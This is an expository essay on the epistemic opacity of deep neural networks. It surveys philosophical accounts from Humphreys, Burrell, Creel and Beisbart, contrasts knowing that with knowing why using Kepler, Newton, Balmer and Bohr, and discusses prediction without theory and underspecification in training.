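# Epistemic opacity of deep neural networks: how a model can reach right conclusions that nobody can explain

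## What a neural network computes, and what it means not to know how

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Engineers arrange the layers and write a procedure that adjusts the numbers in them. A computer then runs that procedure on a large set of examples until the outputs are right often enough. Such programs recognise faces, translate, predict the structure of proteins and hold conversations. Philosophers of science call a process *epistemically opaque* to a person who does not know everything about it that matters for knowledge, and deep networks have become a much discussed case.

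A neural network can be opaque even when nothing about it is secret. Anyone who has the file of a trained network can print every number in it and every intermediate result between an input and its output. Nearly all of those results come from multiplying and adding. Yet the engineers who built the network usually cannot explain, in terms a person could follow, how it gets from a photograph of a dog to the word "dog", or why it fails on the next photograph. It is easier to see how someone can have all the numbers but no explanation by starting with a network small enough to explain.

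### Neurons, weights and training

A *neuron* is one unit of a network. It takes several numbers x1, x2, … xn, multiplies each by a number called a *weight*, adds up the products together with a constant b, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function f:

a = f(w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn + b)

The result a is the neuron's *activation* on that input. A common choice for f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). With inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −1, and a constant of 4, the sum is 1 − 3 + 4 = 2, so the activation is also 2. If the constant is 1 instead, the sum is −1 and the activation is 0. A *layer* is a row of neurons that receive the same inputs and pass their activations to the next row. A network is deep when it has several layers between its input and output.

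Training sets the weights (and the constants, which count as weights from here on). It begins with random values and a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. *Gradient descent* then asks, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight rose a little, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

w ← w − η · (slope of the loss with respect to w)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Take a network with a single weight that computes y = w·x, and one training example with input 2 and correct answer 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 2, the error is −4 and the loss, the squared error, is 16. The slope of the loss is 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16. With η = 0.05, the new weight is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, the output rises to 3.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. A second step raises the weight to 2.28, and further steps move it closer to 3, where the output is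 correct.

Real training does this to every weight at once, usually on a small random batch of examples, and repeats it many times. The update rule is short and public, and it contains nothing about dogs or proteins.

### A network that a person can read

Many staircases have a lamp with two switches, one at the foot and one at the head, wired so that the lamp is on when exactly one switch is up. Write 1 for up and 0 for down, and let a network with two neurons in the middle predict the lamp:

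h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The neuron h1 counts the switches that are up. The neuron h2 stays at zero unless both are up, and the output is the count with 2 taken off in that one case. This is an *internal route*: the steps that lead from an input to an output, described so that a person can follow them. (The ReLU is doing real work here. Without it the formula collapses to 2 − x1 − x2, which puts the lamp on when both switches are down.)

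Someone who has the route can also say what would happen if things were otherwise. Change the −2 in the last line to −1 and the network computes "at least one switch is up". Change it to 0 and the output is simply the count. The table of answers alone would not support such predictions, because other networks produce the same table. Here is one:

g1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

g2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y = g1 + g2

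The differencing network is right in all four cases, but it measures the difference between the switches instead of counting. When both switches are set halfway, at 0.5, the counting network outputs 1 and the differencing network outputs 0. Testing the networks on only the four ordinary cases would not reveal this difference.

Now suppose that training had set the weights, and that there were a billion of them. A single layer of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs each already has a million. A person reading one weight a second without stopping would need almost 32 years to read them all, and would learn little from any single weight. In the lamp network, for example, doubling the weights going into h1 and halving the weight coming out would leave every output unchanged.

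A trained network differs from the lamp network in more than size, because nobody chose what each neuron would do, whereas a designer decided that h1 should count. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, takes this point from the later work of the philosopher Paul Humphreys. People build the hardware, the software and the general architecture, while the computer constructs the details of the internal representations. Humphreys describes these representations as implicit and spread over many units, so a reader has to infer or transform something to find out what they refer to. One neuron may respond to several seemingly unrelated things, possibly because the network stores more features than it has neurons (the superposition hypothesis).

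### Humphreys' definition

The vocabulary of opacity is older than current neural networks. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) traces the philosophical discussion back to a 2004 book in which Humphreys wrote that most steps in many computer simulations are "not open to direct inspection and verification". *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gave the definition that most later writers start from. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if they do not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is *essentially* opaque if they could not know them all, given the kind of being they are. Humphreys had not separated these two senses in 2004, when he used a single term.

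The definition is relative to a person, a time and what counts as relevant. The lamp network is opaque to someone who has never seen a ReLU, but it stops being opaque to that person after ten minutes with the table. A reader who wants to know which function the network computes can ignore the currents in the chip that runs it, but an engineer looking for a hardware fault cannot. Humphreys gives the example of a step in a mathematical proof, which one reader takes as part of the justification of the theorem and another finds trivial enough to leave out. He adds that relevance depends on the kind of process involved.

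In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif describes how opacity depends on the person. Two people may differ in what they know about a model and what they want from it, often with no common standard for what they ought to know. But all human beings share limits on how much information they can take in and how complex it can be. Essential opacity is a claim about those shared limits and the means people realistically have, so it does not imply that no possible mind could understand the process.

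Whether a large network is essentially opaque to human beings therefore depends on which elements count as relevant. If every multiplication is relevant, the 32-year calculation shows that the network is essentially opaque. But people who understand the lamp network do so through a coarser description, "count, then take off 2 if both are up", not by remembering its multiplications. If the relevant elements of a large network are of that coarser sort, whether such a description exists and whether anyone can find it are empirical questions.

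### Sources, levels and kinds

Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to read chest X-rays, and the network marks one patient's scan as probable pneumonia. The doctor wants to know why but can't get an explanation. Several writers have classified the possible reasons for this. Doboszewski and Elder (2026) survey these classifications in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* before asking when astronomers may rely on opaque methods.

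Burrell (2016) sorted opacity by its source: secrecy, lack of skill, or complexity. A vendor may keep a model's weights secret. A doctor may have the weights but be unable to read code. Or the vendor's own engineers, with full access and years of training, may be unable to follow the computation because of its scale and complexity. A court order can end the secrecy and a programming course can supply the skill, but neither makes the computation less complex. The sources can also occur separately. Doboszewski and Elder cite Rudin's discussion of COMPAS, a program that United States courts use to estimate whether an offender will reoffend. It is closed to outsiders because a company owns it, though its documentation indicates that it is not too complex to understand. The blog essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* criticizes Burrell for naming three kinds of opacity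 without defining opacity itself, and treats the kind that comes from complexity as a variant of Humphreys' notion. That kind matters for deep networks because it remains after a company has disclosed everything to experts.

Creel (2020) distinguishes three levels at which knowledge of a system can be missing. The first is the algorithm, the general rule by which the X-ray network goes from pixels to a verdict. The second is the code that carries out the rule. Someone who knows the rule but not the code could miss a bug that flips every image left to right. The third is the particular run, on this machine with this file. Someone who understands both the algorithm and the code may still not know whether a faulty chip or a badly scaled image produced the verdict. Creel holds that anyone trying to reduce opacity has to consider all three. The distinction helps in assessing a common claim, that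 a company has made its model transparent by publishing its code. For a trained network, the published code may contain little more than the update rule and the layout of the layers, while the general rule from pixels to verdict is in the weights.

In 2022, Boge separated two dimensions of the opacity of deep networks: how a network learns and what it learns. For the X-ray network, the *how* is the path by which thousands of small updates moved the weights from random values to useful ones. The *what* is the feature of the scans that the network came to rely on, which might be a shadow in the lung or a mark left by one type of scanner. An investigator can make progress on one without addressing the other. For example, blanking out the corner of each scan and seeing the accuracy fall reveals something about what the network uses, but not how it came to use it. Greif describes Boge's first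 dimension more broadly, as a lack of insight into how the model operates. This difference matters here because Greif's description also covers how the network operates after training has ended.

Søgaard distinguished between these in 2023. A network is *inference-opaque* if experts cannot say why it gives a particular output for a particular input, and *training-opaque* if they cannot say why its weights took these values, given the training data. The one-weight network from earlier shows how a model can be training-opaque without being inference-opaque. Suppose we add another training example, with input 1 and correct answer 1, and start again from w = 1 with the same learning rate. The weight ends at 1.72 if the old example comes first, and at 1.8 if the new one does. Someone who sees only the final weight of 1.72 knows that the network multiplies any input by 1.72, but cannot tell which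 examples produced that weight or in what order.

The reverse also happens. Suppose a pneumonia score adds up a million small tallies, each of which a clerk could recompute from the hospital's records. Every tally can be traced to its source, yet nobody can survey the million contributions that pushed one patient's score over the threshold. Doboszewski and Elder report that Søgaard examined five properties of deep networks as possible causes: their size, their use of continuous values, their non-linearity, their parameters' lack of assigned meaning, and their step-by-step training. Judging by these two cases, size is enough to make an answer hard to explain, and training that depends on the order of examples is enough to make the weights hard to explain. The lamp network is non-linear and perfectly readable, so non-linearity alone is not enough for either.

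### Disputes over the definition

Beisbart finds the central terms of Humphreys' definition unclear. To "know" an element of a process might mean knowing that it exists, what it does, what its inputs and outputs were, or whether its result is correct. "Relevant" is a bigger problem because it creates a dilemma about the size of the elements. If they are large, such as whole layers, there are few enough for a person to inspect what each one produced, so the process hardly seems opaque. If they are small, such as single additions, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant.

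Durán and Formanek proposed a revised definition, on which a process is opaque when a person cannot survey all the steps of the justification. In practice, surveying the steps means checking by hand that they are correct. Beisbart replies that this only renames the task of verifying that a program solves its equations properly. The definition suits neural networks even less well, because a doctor who asks why a network flagged a scan is not asking whether its arithmetic was correct.

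Beisbart's main argument uses an imaginary super-scientist called Susan, who knows every computation in a simulation and has checked each one. She may still not grasp how the steps are connected. She may know that a variable exceeded 1 at one step, and know the values at the previous step, without seeing that those values are the reason. She also may not be able to say what would have followed if one step had gone differently. She lacks understanding, which Beisbart includes in a new definition of opacity. A method is opaque to the extent that average scientists, having just set it up and applied it, find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. Understanding here includes being able to work out how a changed cause would change the outcome, and what change would produce a different outcome. Both are easy with the lamp network, where it is clear that changing −2 to −1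 makes the output "at least one" and that someone who wants that output can get it by making this change. With the X-ray network, Susan could know every activation and still be unable to do either.

Scientists can learn more about a program by running it again with different inputs. Beisbart argues that this has limits in the case he studies, climate models, because reruns take a great deal of computing time and mostly give a qualitative feel for the model when scientists want quantities. Computing time is less of an obstacle with trained networks, many of which answer in seconds, so a researcher can try thousands of altered scans in an afternoon. But this only produces a long table of further answers, and the two lamp networks have already shown how little such a table may help in predicting the next untried case. Reruns therefore reduce a network's opacity without removing it, and Beisbart's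 definition allows for this improvement because it depends only on whether understanding is difficult.

San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that Humphreys' own definitions already allow opacity to be a matter of degree, although most of the literature has treated it as something a process either has or lacks. A person's knowledge improves over time, two people differ in what they can grasp, and one process may be more opaque than another to the same person. On this reading, a process is essentially opaque to a person if they can reduce its opacity only to a certain level.

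San Pedro's example is a swinging pendulum, whose motion obeys an equation containing the sine of the angle θ:

d²θ/dt² + (g/L)·sin θ = 0

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the length of the pendulum. San Pedro treats this equation as one for a computer to solve numerically, by a process that people cannot follow step by step. For small swings, though, sin θ is almost equal to θ. Replacing sin θ with θ gives an equation with a one-line solution, θ(t) = θ₀·cos(√(g/L)·t), where θ₀ is the largest angle of the swing. Expert knowledge has made an opaque calculation transparent. San Pedro raises the worry that the opacity may only have moved into the expert's judgement that the simplification is allowed. The simple formula also holds only for small swings. At 10 degrees θ and sin θ differ by about half a per cent, and at 90 degrees by more than half. People who explain a large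 network by replacing it with a simple approximation also give up accuracy for clarity, usually without a textbook that shows where the approximation stops being good.

Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, disputes an assumption that all of these accounts share to some degree, that opacity comes from a limit in the person, whether missing skill, poor practice or human nature. Alvarado argues that some opacity, including some in machine learning, does not arise from such limits and does not change when they do. The weight of 1.72 illustrates this. If nobody kept a record of the training examples, no amount of intelligence could recover them from that number, because endlessly many sets of examples lead to it. This still counts as opacity by Humphreys' first definition, and it affects everybody. It fits the second definition poorly, because the reason the history is out of reach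 has nothing to do with the nature of the person looking for it. Alvarado's point therefore leaves the basic definition standing, but it is a reason not to equate "opaque" with "too much for a human mind". People could learn some of what they do not know about networks by keeping better records, but not by being more intelligent.

### Four things one may not know

When someone says that nobody knows how the X-ray network works, they may mean any of four things. The first is that nobody knows how training produced the network, including which scans pushed the weights to their present values and why training arrived at this solution when others would have fitted the data equally well. The second is that nobody knows what the network's internal states stand for, so no one can say what a neuron is responding to when it is strongly active on a scan. The third is that nobody can say which steps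 led to the answer for a particular patient, and what change in the scan would have reversed it. The fourth is that nobody knows why the pattern the network uses holds in the world. If the network relies on a faint texture in the lower lung, for example, we may not know how pneumonia produces that texture, or whether the disease produces it at all. A lack of evidence on this fourth point is called link uncertainty.

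A person can close some of these gaps and leave others open. For example, a researcher may identify what one neuron responds to without learning which scans in the training set made it respond that way. For the lamp network, the first three gaps do not exist because a person chose the weights, h1 and h2 have plain meanings, and the table gives every step. The fourth remains because the weights contain nothing about the wiring, which is what makes the lamp go on when the switches differ.

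## Knowing that and knowing why: what an explicit theory supplies

Someone who has memorised the lamp's four settings knows that it lights when the switches differ, but an electrician who has traced the wires also knows why. Aristotle drew this distinction in *Posterior Analytics* in the fourth century BC, and pointed out that a good argument can establish a fact without giving the reason for it.

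Aristotle's example comes from astronomy. Planets do not twinkle, and lights that do not twinkle are near, so planets are near. The argument is valid, but planets are not near because they do not twinkle. The reversed argument explains why planets do not twinkle: they are near, and near lights do not twinkle. Here the term that links premise to conclusion, nearness, names the cause, and he holds that anyone who asks why is looking for a link of that kind.

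Modern astronomy explains more fully why stars twinkle and planets don't. Moving air bends starlight back and forth, and a star is so far away that it appears as a single point, which flickers as a whole. A planet appears as a small disc, and the flickers from different parts of the disc mostly cancel. Above the atmosphere no star twinkles, so an astronaut who still relied on the rule that steady lights are near would conclude that every star is close. We can predict this failure from the explanation, but not from years of using the rule successfully on the ground.

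One person may know a fact and another the reason for it. Aristotle remarks later in the same chapter that physicians know that round wounds heal slowly, but that it is for the geometer to know why. A likely reason is that wounds close from the edge, and a circle has the shortest edge for its area. A round wound of one square centimetre has an edge of 3.5 cm, against 4 cm for a square wound of the same area. A doctor who relies on the X-ray network is in the physician's position, except that perhaps nobody knows why the network's conclusions are right.

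### Kepler's rule and Newton's derivation

In 1619 Johannes Kepler published a rule that connects a planet's year with its distance from the Sun:

T = a^1.5

T is the length of the planet's year in Earth years, and a is its average distance from the Sun, with the Earth's distance as 1. Mars has a = 1.524, so its year is 1.524^1.5 = 1.88 Earth years, which is correct. Nothing about the rule is opaque, since anyone can do the calculation on paper. But Kepler found it by comparing numbers, and it gives no hint of why the exponent is 1.5.

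Newton derived the rule from his law of gravity and his laws of motion. For a circular orbit the derivation takes two lines. The Sun, of mass M, pulls on a planet of mass m with the force on the left, and a body needs the force on the right to go round a circle of radius a once in every time T:

G·M·m/a² = m·4π²·a/T²

T² = 4π²a³/(G·M)

G is the constant that sets the strength of gravity. With the Sun's mass for M, Newton's formula gives Mars a year of 1.88 Earth years, the same answer as Kepler's law.

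Newton's formula has an advantage over Kepler's rule when the central mass changes. If the Sun had twice its mass and Mars kept its distance, M would double, T would shrink by a factor of √2, and the year of Mars would last 1.33 Earth years. Kepler's rule cannot give that figure because it does not include the Sun's mass. The periods of Jupiter's moons also grow as a^1.5, but Kepler's rule with the planets' constant would have Callisto circle Jupiter in about half a day, when it actually takes 16.7. In Newton's formula, the constant depends on the central mass. Jupiter has about 1/1,047 of the Sun's mass, so every period is √1,047, or about 32, times longer than it would be around the Sun at the same distance.

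People can also test the derivation's premises separately, sometimes without observing planets at all, as Henry Cavendish did in 1798 when he measured the gravitational pull between lead balls. When a prediction fails, astronomers can ask which premise is at fault, whereas a failure of Kepler's rule would have shown only that the rule was wrong. Uranus strayed from its calculated path because the list of planets was incomplete, and the search for the missing one led to Neptune. Mercury strayed because Newton's law of gravity is not exactly true.

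Finally, the derivation shows where its result stops being accurate. The two lines above treat the Sun as fixed, although the planet pulls on it too. Replacing M with M + m corrects for this, and makes Jupiter's year about 0.05 per cent shorter than Kepler's rule implies, or roughly two days in twelve years. Newton could calculate this error before anyone looked for it.

### What philosophers take knowing why to be

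Carl Hempel's account of explanation was the most influential of the mid-twentieth century. He held that to explain something is to derive it from true premises, including at least one law of nature without which the derivation would fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of Mars's future position, which follows from Newton's laws, the relevant masses and the planet's present position and velocity. Such an explanation shows that the event was to be expected.

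Aristotle would have recognized the standard objection to Hempel's account, which is that a derivation can meet its conditions without explaining the conclusion. We can derive the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun, and we can also derive the height from the shadow and the angle. Both derivations use the same laws of light and meet Hempel's conditions, but the shadow does not explain the pole's height. A derivation may also contain irrelevant premises. If John Jones takes birth control pills, and no man who takes them becomes pregnant, it follows that Jones does not become pregnant, but the pills do not explain why.

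An explanation of why the X-ray network printed "pneumonia" can easily meet Hempel's conditions, because the weights, the pixels and the laws that govern the chip entail that output. But none of these premises is about lungs. Explaining why the patient has a shadow on the scan, or why that shadow goes with disease, would require laws of physiology, which the network's file does not contain.

James Woodward deals with the flagpole by asking what would happen if someone intervened. On his account, an explanation states how one quantity depends on another, E = f(C), using a formula that stays correct when someone changes C from outside. Lengthening the pole lengthens the shadow, but shortening the shadow with a second lamp does not change the pole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) uses a long charged wire as its example. Coulomb's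 law gives the strength of the electric field around the wire, and also what the field would be if someone bent the wire into a loop or flattened it into a plane. The wire's colour is not part of the explanation because repainting the wire would not change the field.

Woodward adds that some of these dependences hold over a wider range of changes than others, so on his account knowing why is a matter of degree. The force in a spring is proportional to how far it is stretched, until the spring breaks. Newton's law of gravity holds over far larger changes in mass and distance, though it too fails where general relativity matters.

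Rerunning a network on altered scans shows how its output would change, but not how the patient's disease would. The network learned which scans go with pneumonia from observed cases, without experiments that changed one thing in the lung at a time. If it relies on a mark left by one hospital's scanner, removing the mark will lower the network's score without curing the patient. Woodward would therefore want evidence from outside the network that the disease can be changed through the pattern, or at least that the pattern changes with the disease.

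Other philosophers identify knowing why with what a person can do. Alison Hills (2016), in *Understanding Why*, describes it as the ability to follow an explanation, put it in one's own words, and draw the right conclusion in a similar case where the reasons differ a little. A student who can recite Newton's formula but cannot tell whether a heavier star makes a planet's year longer or shorter does not understand the formula. Henk de Regt (2017), in *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, calls a theory intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Boge and Grünke, in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, take a similar test from the physicist Richard Feynman, who thought that people understand an equation when they can tell what its solutions will be like without solving it.

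This test is demanding, because a network's builders would have to look at a new scan and say roughly what the network will answer, and why, before they run it. Boge and Grünke contrast this kind of insight with a more pragmatic standard, which they find in the work of the philosopher Johannes Lenhard. By that standard, people understand a device if they can use it to control things, so a hospital that treats patients better with the network's help already understands something. But an astronaut with a good record of judging distances by twinkling would also have met that standard before launch, even though the method would fail in space.

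Philosophers disagree about whether a model has to be intelligible to help anyone understand the world. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* sets out the natural thought that it does, since scientists could hardly transfer an understanding of the model to the world if they did not have one. Emily Sullivan holds that understanding phenomena does not require a simple or transparent model. Whether or not transparency is required, it is not enough on its own. Kepler's rule is as transparent as a model can be, and it still leaves the reason for the planets' periods unknown.

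### Facts that waited for their reasons

Facts without reasons were common in science long before computers. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found a formula for four colours of light that glowing hydrogen gives off:

λ = 364.56 · n²/(n² − 4)

Here λ is the wavelength in nanometres. Setting n to 3, 4, 5 and 6 gives 656.2, 486.1, 434.0 and 410.1, which closely match the measurements. Balmer did not know why the formula worked. Boge and Grünke use it to argue that finding a pattern without an underlying model is not peculiar to machine learning. They stress that the explanation was not missing for lack of computing power. Physicists first had to invent new concepts.

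In 1913 Niels Bohr proposed that the electron in a hydrogen atom can have only certain energies, and that the atom gives off light when the electron drops from one to another. Balmer's constant then follows from the mass and charge of the electron and a few other constants that physicists had already measured. Bohr could also predict the effect of a different nucleus. A helium atom that has lost one of its two electrons has twice the nuclear charge of hydrogen, so the energies should be four times as large. This identified helium as the source of some puzzling lines that astronomers had attributed to hydrogen. When a critic pointed out that the measured ratio was not quite 4, Bohr allowed for the slight motion of the nucleus and got 4.0016, which matched. He could not explain why only certain energies are allowed. Quantum mechanics addressed that question in the 1920s, but every such explanation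 rests on some fact that has not yet been explained.

Medicine has many cases of this sort. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and doctors prescribed it for seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and fever. Prostaglandins also help to protect the stomach lining, so Vane's finding explained both the drug's benefit and a well-known side effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a randomised trial can show that a drug causes recovery without revealing how. Doctors before Vane therefore knew part of the reason a headache had gone. They could say that aspirin had relieved it, and that it would probably have lasted longer without the drug, but not why aspirin has this effect or which other substances might share it. They could not have learned this from more trials of the same kind.

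AlphaFold2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, became able in 2020 to accurately predict the shape a protein folds into from its chain of amino acids. In *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, Boge compares about 300,000 structures known from experiment with more than 200 million predicted ones, and notes that the predictions do not explain why a protein folds as it does or by what mechanism. Biologists are in Balmer's position, except that AlphaFold2 gives them no one-line formula to examine. Bohr could see from the shape of Balmer's formula, a difference between two terms, what a theory had to produce.

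### Derivation, simulation and network

Reasons can be available even where nobody can follow every step. Newton's two-line derivation ignores the pull of the planets on one another. To include it, astronomers have a computer work out all the forces at one moment, move each planet a little way, and start again. A century in steps of one hour takes 876,600 rounds, which nobody is going to check by hand. Humphreys would call the process opaque. But each round applies Newton's law, and the Sun's mass is a single number in the program, so anyone can find out what a heavier Sun would do by changing that number and running the program again.

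Suppose someone trains a network to predict orbital periods from the distances of many bodies that orbit the Sun. It may well return 1.88 years for Mars. But the Sun's mass was the same in every example, so no input represents it, and there is no reason to expect that any weight does. A user therefore has no way to change the Sun's mass and get a new prediction.

| | Derivation on paper | Simulation | Trained network |
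| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What leads from input to output | Laws stated as premises | Equations that come mostly from theory | Weights fitted to examples |
| Can a person follow every step? | Yes | No | No |
| How to ask what a heavier Sun would do | Change M in the formula | Change M and run again | No place for M unless the examples varied it |
| How the limits of validity come to light | From the premises | From the premises and from tests of the program | From tests on further cases |

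The simulations behind ATLAS, which Boge and Grünke examine, show why the word "mostly" is in the table. ATLAS is one of the large experiments at the CERN particle accelerator near Geneva. One set of programs simulates a collision between protons, from the first hard impact to the particles that fly off, and another simulates what those particles do in the detector. About a million lines of code can be relevant, and translating them into machine instructions may multiply that number by a hundred. Some parts of the simulations rest on fundamental theory. For other parts, the materials are too complicated or the energies too low for the theory to yield an answer, so physicists use functions with free parameters that they have fitted to data.

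Even so, Boge and Grünke argue that the physicists understand the whole fairly well. They wrote each part for a purpose and know which piece of physics it represents. The 250,000 lines specific to ATLAS come with about 70,000 lines of comments, and the collaboration tests the parts separately and together, some of them every day. The physicists also know how the parts can conflict. For example, two stages of the simulation can produce the same final particles, so the program uses a rule designed for this overlap to avoid counting them twice. The remaining opacity comes from complexity, and teams can reduce it by dividing the work and writing things down.

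Boge and Grünke compare this with a study by Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson (2014), who trained networks to pick out collisions that would contain a new, heavy kind of Higgs boson. The difficulty is that ordinary collisions can leave the same debris. Physicists separate the two by calculating the mass of the short-lived particle that broke up into the debris. For two fragments with energies E₁ and E₂ and momenta p₁ and p₂, in suitable units,

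m² = (E₁ + E₂)² − |p₁ + p₂|²

If two photons with 60 units of energy each fly off in opposite directions, their momenta cancel, and a particle that decayed into them would have a mass of 120 in the same units. If they fly in the same direction, the calculated mass is zero. A cluster of events at one particular mass is a sign of a particle.

Baldi and his co-authors gave some networks such calculated masses and others only the more direct measurements, mainly momenta. They trained the networks on 2.6 million collisions and tested them on another 500,000. Deep networks with five hidden layers, given only the direct measurements, did better than shallow networks given both the measurements and the masses. Adding the masses improved the deep networks only slightly, so the physicists' knowledge of which combinations matter was almost unnecessary for getting the right answer. Boge and Grünke describe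 this as a trade in which physicists get better classification but give up some immediate insight into how the physical quantities are related.

Some of that insight can be recovered. Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2018) reweighted simulated collisions so that one chosen quantity no longer differed between the two kinds of event. In one case, the hypothetical new particle interacts equally with left- and right-handed particles. When they removed the difference in mass, the network did no better than guessing, so the mass had carried all the useful information. In a second case, the particle interacts only with left-handed ones, and the network could still partly distinguish the events until they also removed a quantity related to the angles at which the debris flies off. The procedure works well if someone already suspects which quantities to remove, and in these tests the researchers had put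 the new particle into the simulation themselves.

For this reason Boge and Grünke separate ignorance about the machine from ignorance about the physics behind its success, which they call *model-opacity*. They imagine Laplace's demon, a mind with unlimited calculating power. It could follow every step of a simulation and every update in a network's training, so the opacity of both depends on human limits. But no calculation leads from the network's output to the right theory, just as none led from Balmer's formula to Bohr's model of the atom, and they suspect that even the demon might not find it. They are right to leave the question open, since a mind that powerful might try every theory it could formulate. Their argument also needs the claim that nobody can list all possible theories in advance, which is plausible but unproven.

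The method itself also lacks a theory. In 2019, Campolo and Crawford's *Enchanted Determinism* noted how little theory there was to explain why deep learning is so good at detecting patterns. With his theory, Newton could calculate in advance how far Jupiter would depart from Kepler's rule, whereas an engineer who wants to know how far off a network will be on unusual scans usually has to test it on them.

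### Prediction without theory

The statistician Leo Breiman came close to arguing, in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), that people who need predictions should stop asking for more. Most statisticians, he wrote, start by assuming a simple formula for how nature produces the data, and then estimate the numbers in it. A small minority, with whom Breiman sided, treat nature's mechanism as unknown and look for any procedure that predicts well on new cases. He argued that a formula that predicts badly is a poor description of nature, so explanations drawn from it may be wrong. He also pointed out that many different formulas often fit the same data about equally well but suggest different explanations of which factors matter.

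The statistician David Cox replied that people often want predictions for conditions unlike those in which the data were collected. His example was the effect on cancer rates if doctors used X-rays less. This is one of Woodward's what-if questions, and a model's accuracy on new cases from the original conditions does not answer it. Breiman's criticism of bad formulas still stands, because a simple equation with the wrong variables looks like an explanation and may mislead people more than a black box would.

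Galit Shmueli, in *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010), showed that the two aims can call for different models even when the data are the same. The expected squared error of a prediction has three parts:

error = noise + bias² + variance

Prediction error has three parts. Noise is the part nobody can predict, bias comes from using the wrong kind of formula, and variance comes from estimating the formula's numbers from a limited sample. Suppose a treatment slightly raises some measurement, so that y = 0.1·x + noise, where x is +1 for treated patients and −1 for the others, and the noise has a variance of 1. A statistician who has 25 patients and the right kind of formula must estimate the 0.1. The variance of that estimate is 1/25 = 0.04, so the total expected squared error is 1.04. A colleague who ignores the treatment has nothing to estimate and a bias of 0.1, which adds 0.1² = 0.01, for a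 total of 1.01. The false model therefore predicts better, and the true one overtakes it only with more than 100 patients. Anyone who assumed at 25 patients that the better predictor was also the true model would have wrongly concluded that the treatment does nothing.

Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, went much further than Breiman in a 2008 article called *The End of Theory*. He claimed that scientists with enough data can rely on correlation and let algorithms find patterns, without forming hypotheses about what the patterns might show. His example was Google, which ranked web pages successfully without a theory of why one page is better than another.

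The usual reply is that theory comes in with the data. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, accepts that deep networks often predict accurately without explicit theories of the traditional kind, but points out that people generally give them the problem, the form of the inputs and outputs, the training data and the measure of success. The same holds for older programs. King describes BACON, a system of the 1970s and 1980s that searched tables of measurements for constant ratios and products. One law it recovered was Kepler's rule, which it could find because its users had given it the planets' distances and periods and not, say, their colours. In the X-ray network, the label "pneumonia" depends on a century and a half of medical knowledge.

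The reply correctly shows that prediction depends on theory, but it does not show that the theory used to assign the labels explains the pattern the network finds. Radiologists use medical theory to decide what counts as pneumonia, but that theory does not settle why a faint texture in the lower lung should accompany the disease.

Particle physics shows how much of the theory can come in this way, and the limits. The Higgs networks were trained on simulated collisions, so every example labelled "signal" came from a definite hypothesis about a new particle, and the physicists knew which one. Suppose they now use such a network on real collisions at an energy no accelerator has reached, and it flags an excess of strange events. Boge and Grünke point out that the physicists would then know that something unexpected had turned up, but would have no hypothesis to which the word "signal" referred.

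## How training produces a method that nobody chose

The physicists who train a network on simulated collisions and the engineers of the X-ray network both make many choices before training starts. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists these choices as the architecture, the data, the loss, and the learning rule, including its step size and how it draws the starting weights. The X-ray engineers chose the scans, the number of layers and the penalty for a wrong verdict. They did not specify how to tell pneumonia from a healthy lung, and they probably would not have needed the network if they had known how.

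### Why the loss leaves the method open

The loss compares outputs with correct answers, regardless of how the network reached those outputs. The counting and differencing networks for the staircase lamp both have zero loss, so gradient descent would stop at either one. They disagree at halfway settings, which no training example covers.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do equally well on test cases from the same source as the training data. One of their examples is an epidemic model rather than a neural network. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D per day, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Case counts from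 the first weeks determine only this difference, not β and D separately. The rate is 0.25 both when β = 0.5 and D = 4 and when β = 0.35 and D = 10. But if both epidemics run their course, about 15 per cent of the population is infected at the peak of the first and about 36 per cent at the peak of the second. In their simulations, equally good fits gave peaks that differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the value of D from which the fitting happened to start.

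They then looked for the same thing in deep networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs, changing only the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training such as the starting weights. All 50 scored close to 75.9 per cent on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7 per cent, as expected for pictures unlike those in training, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on pixelated ones. On photographs of household objects in unusual settings, two copies disagreed 51 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

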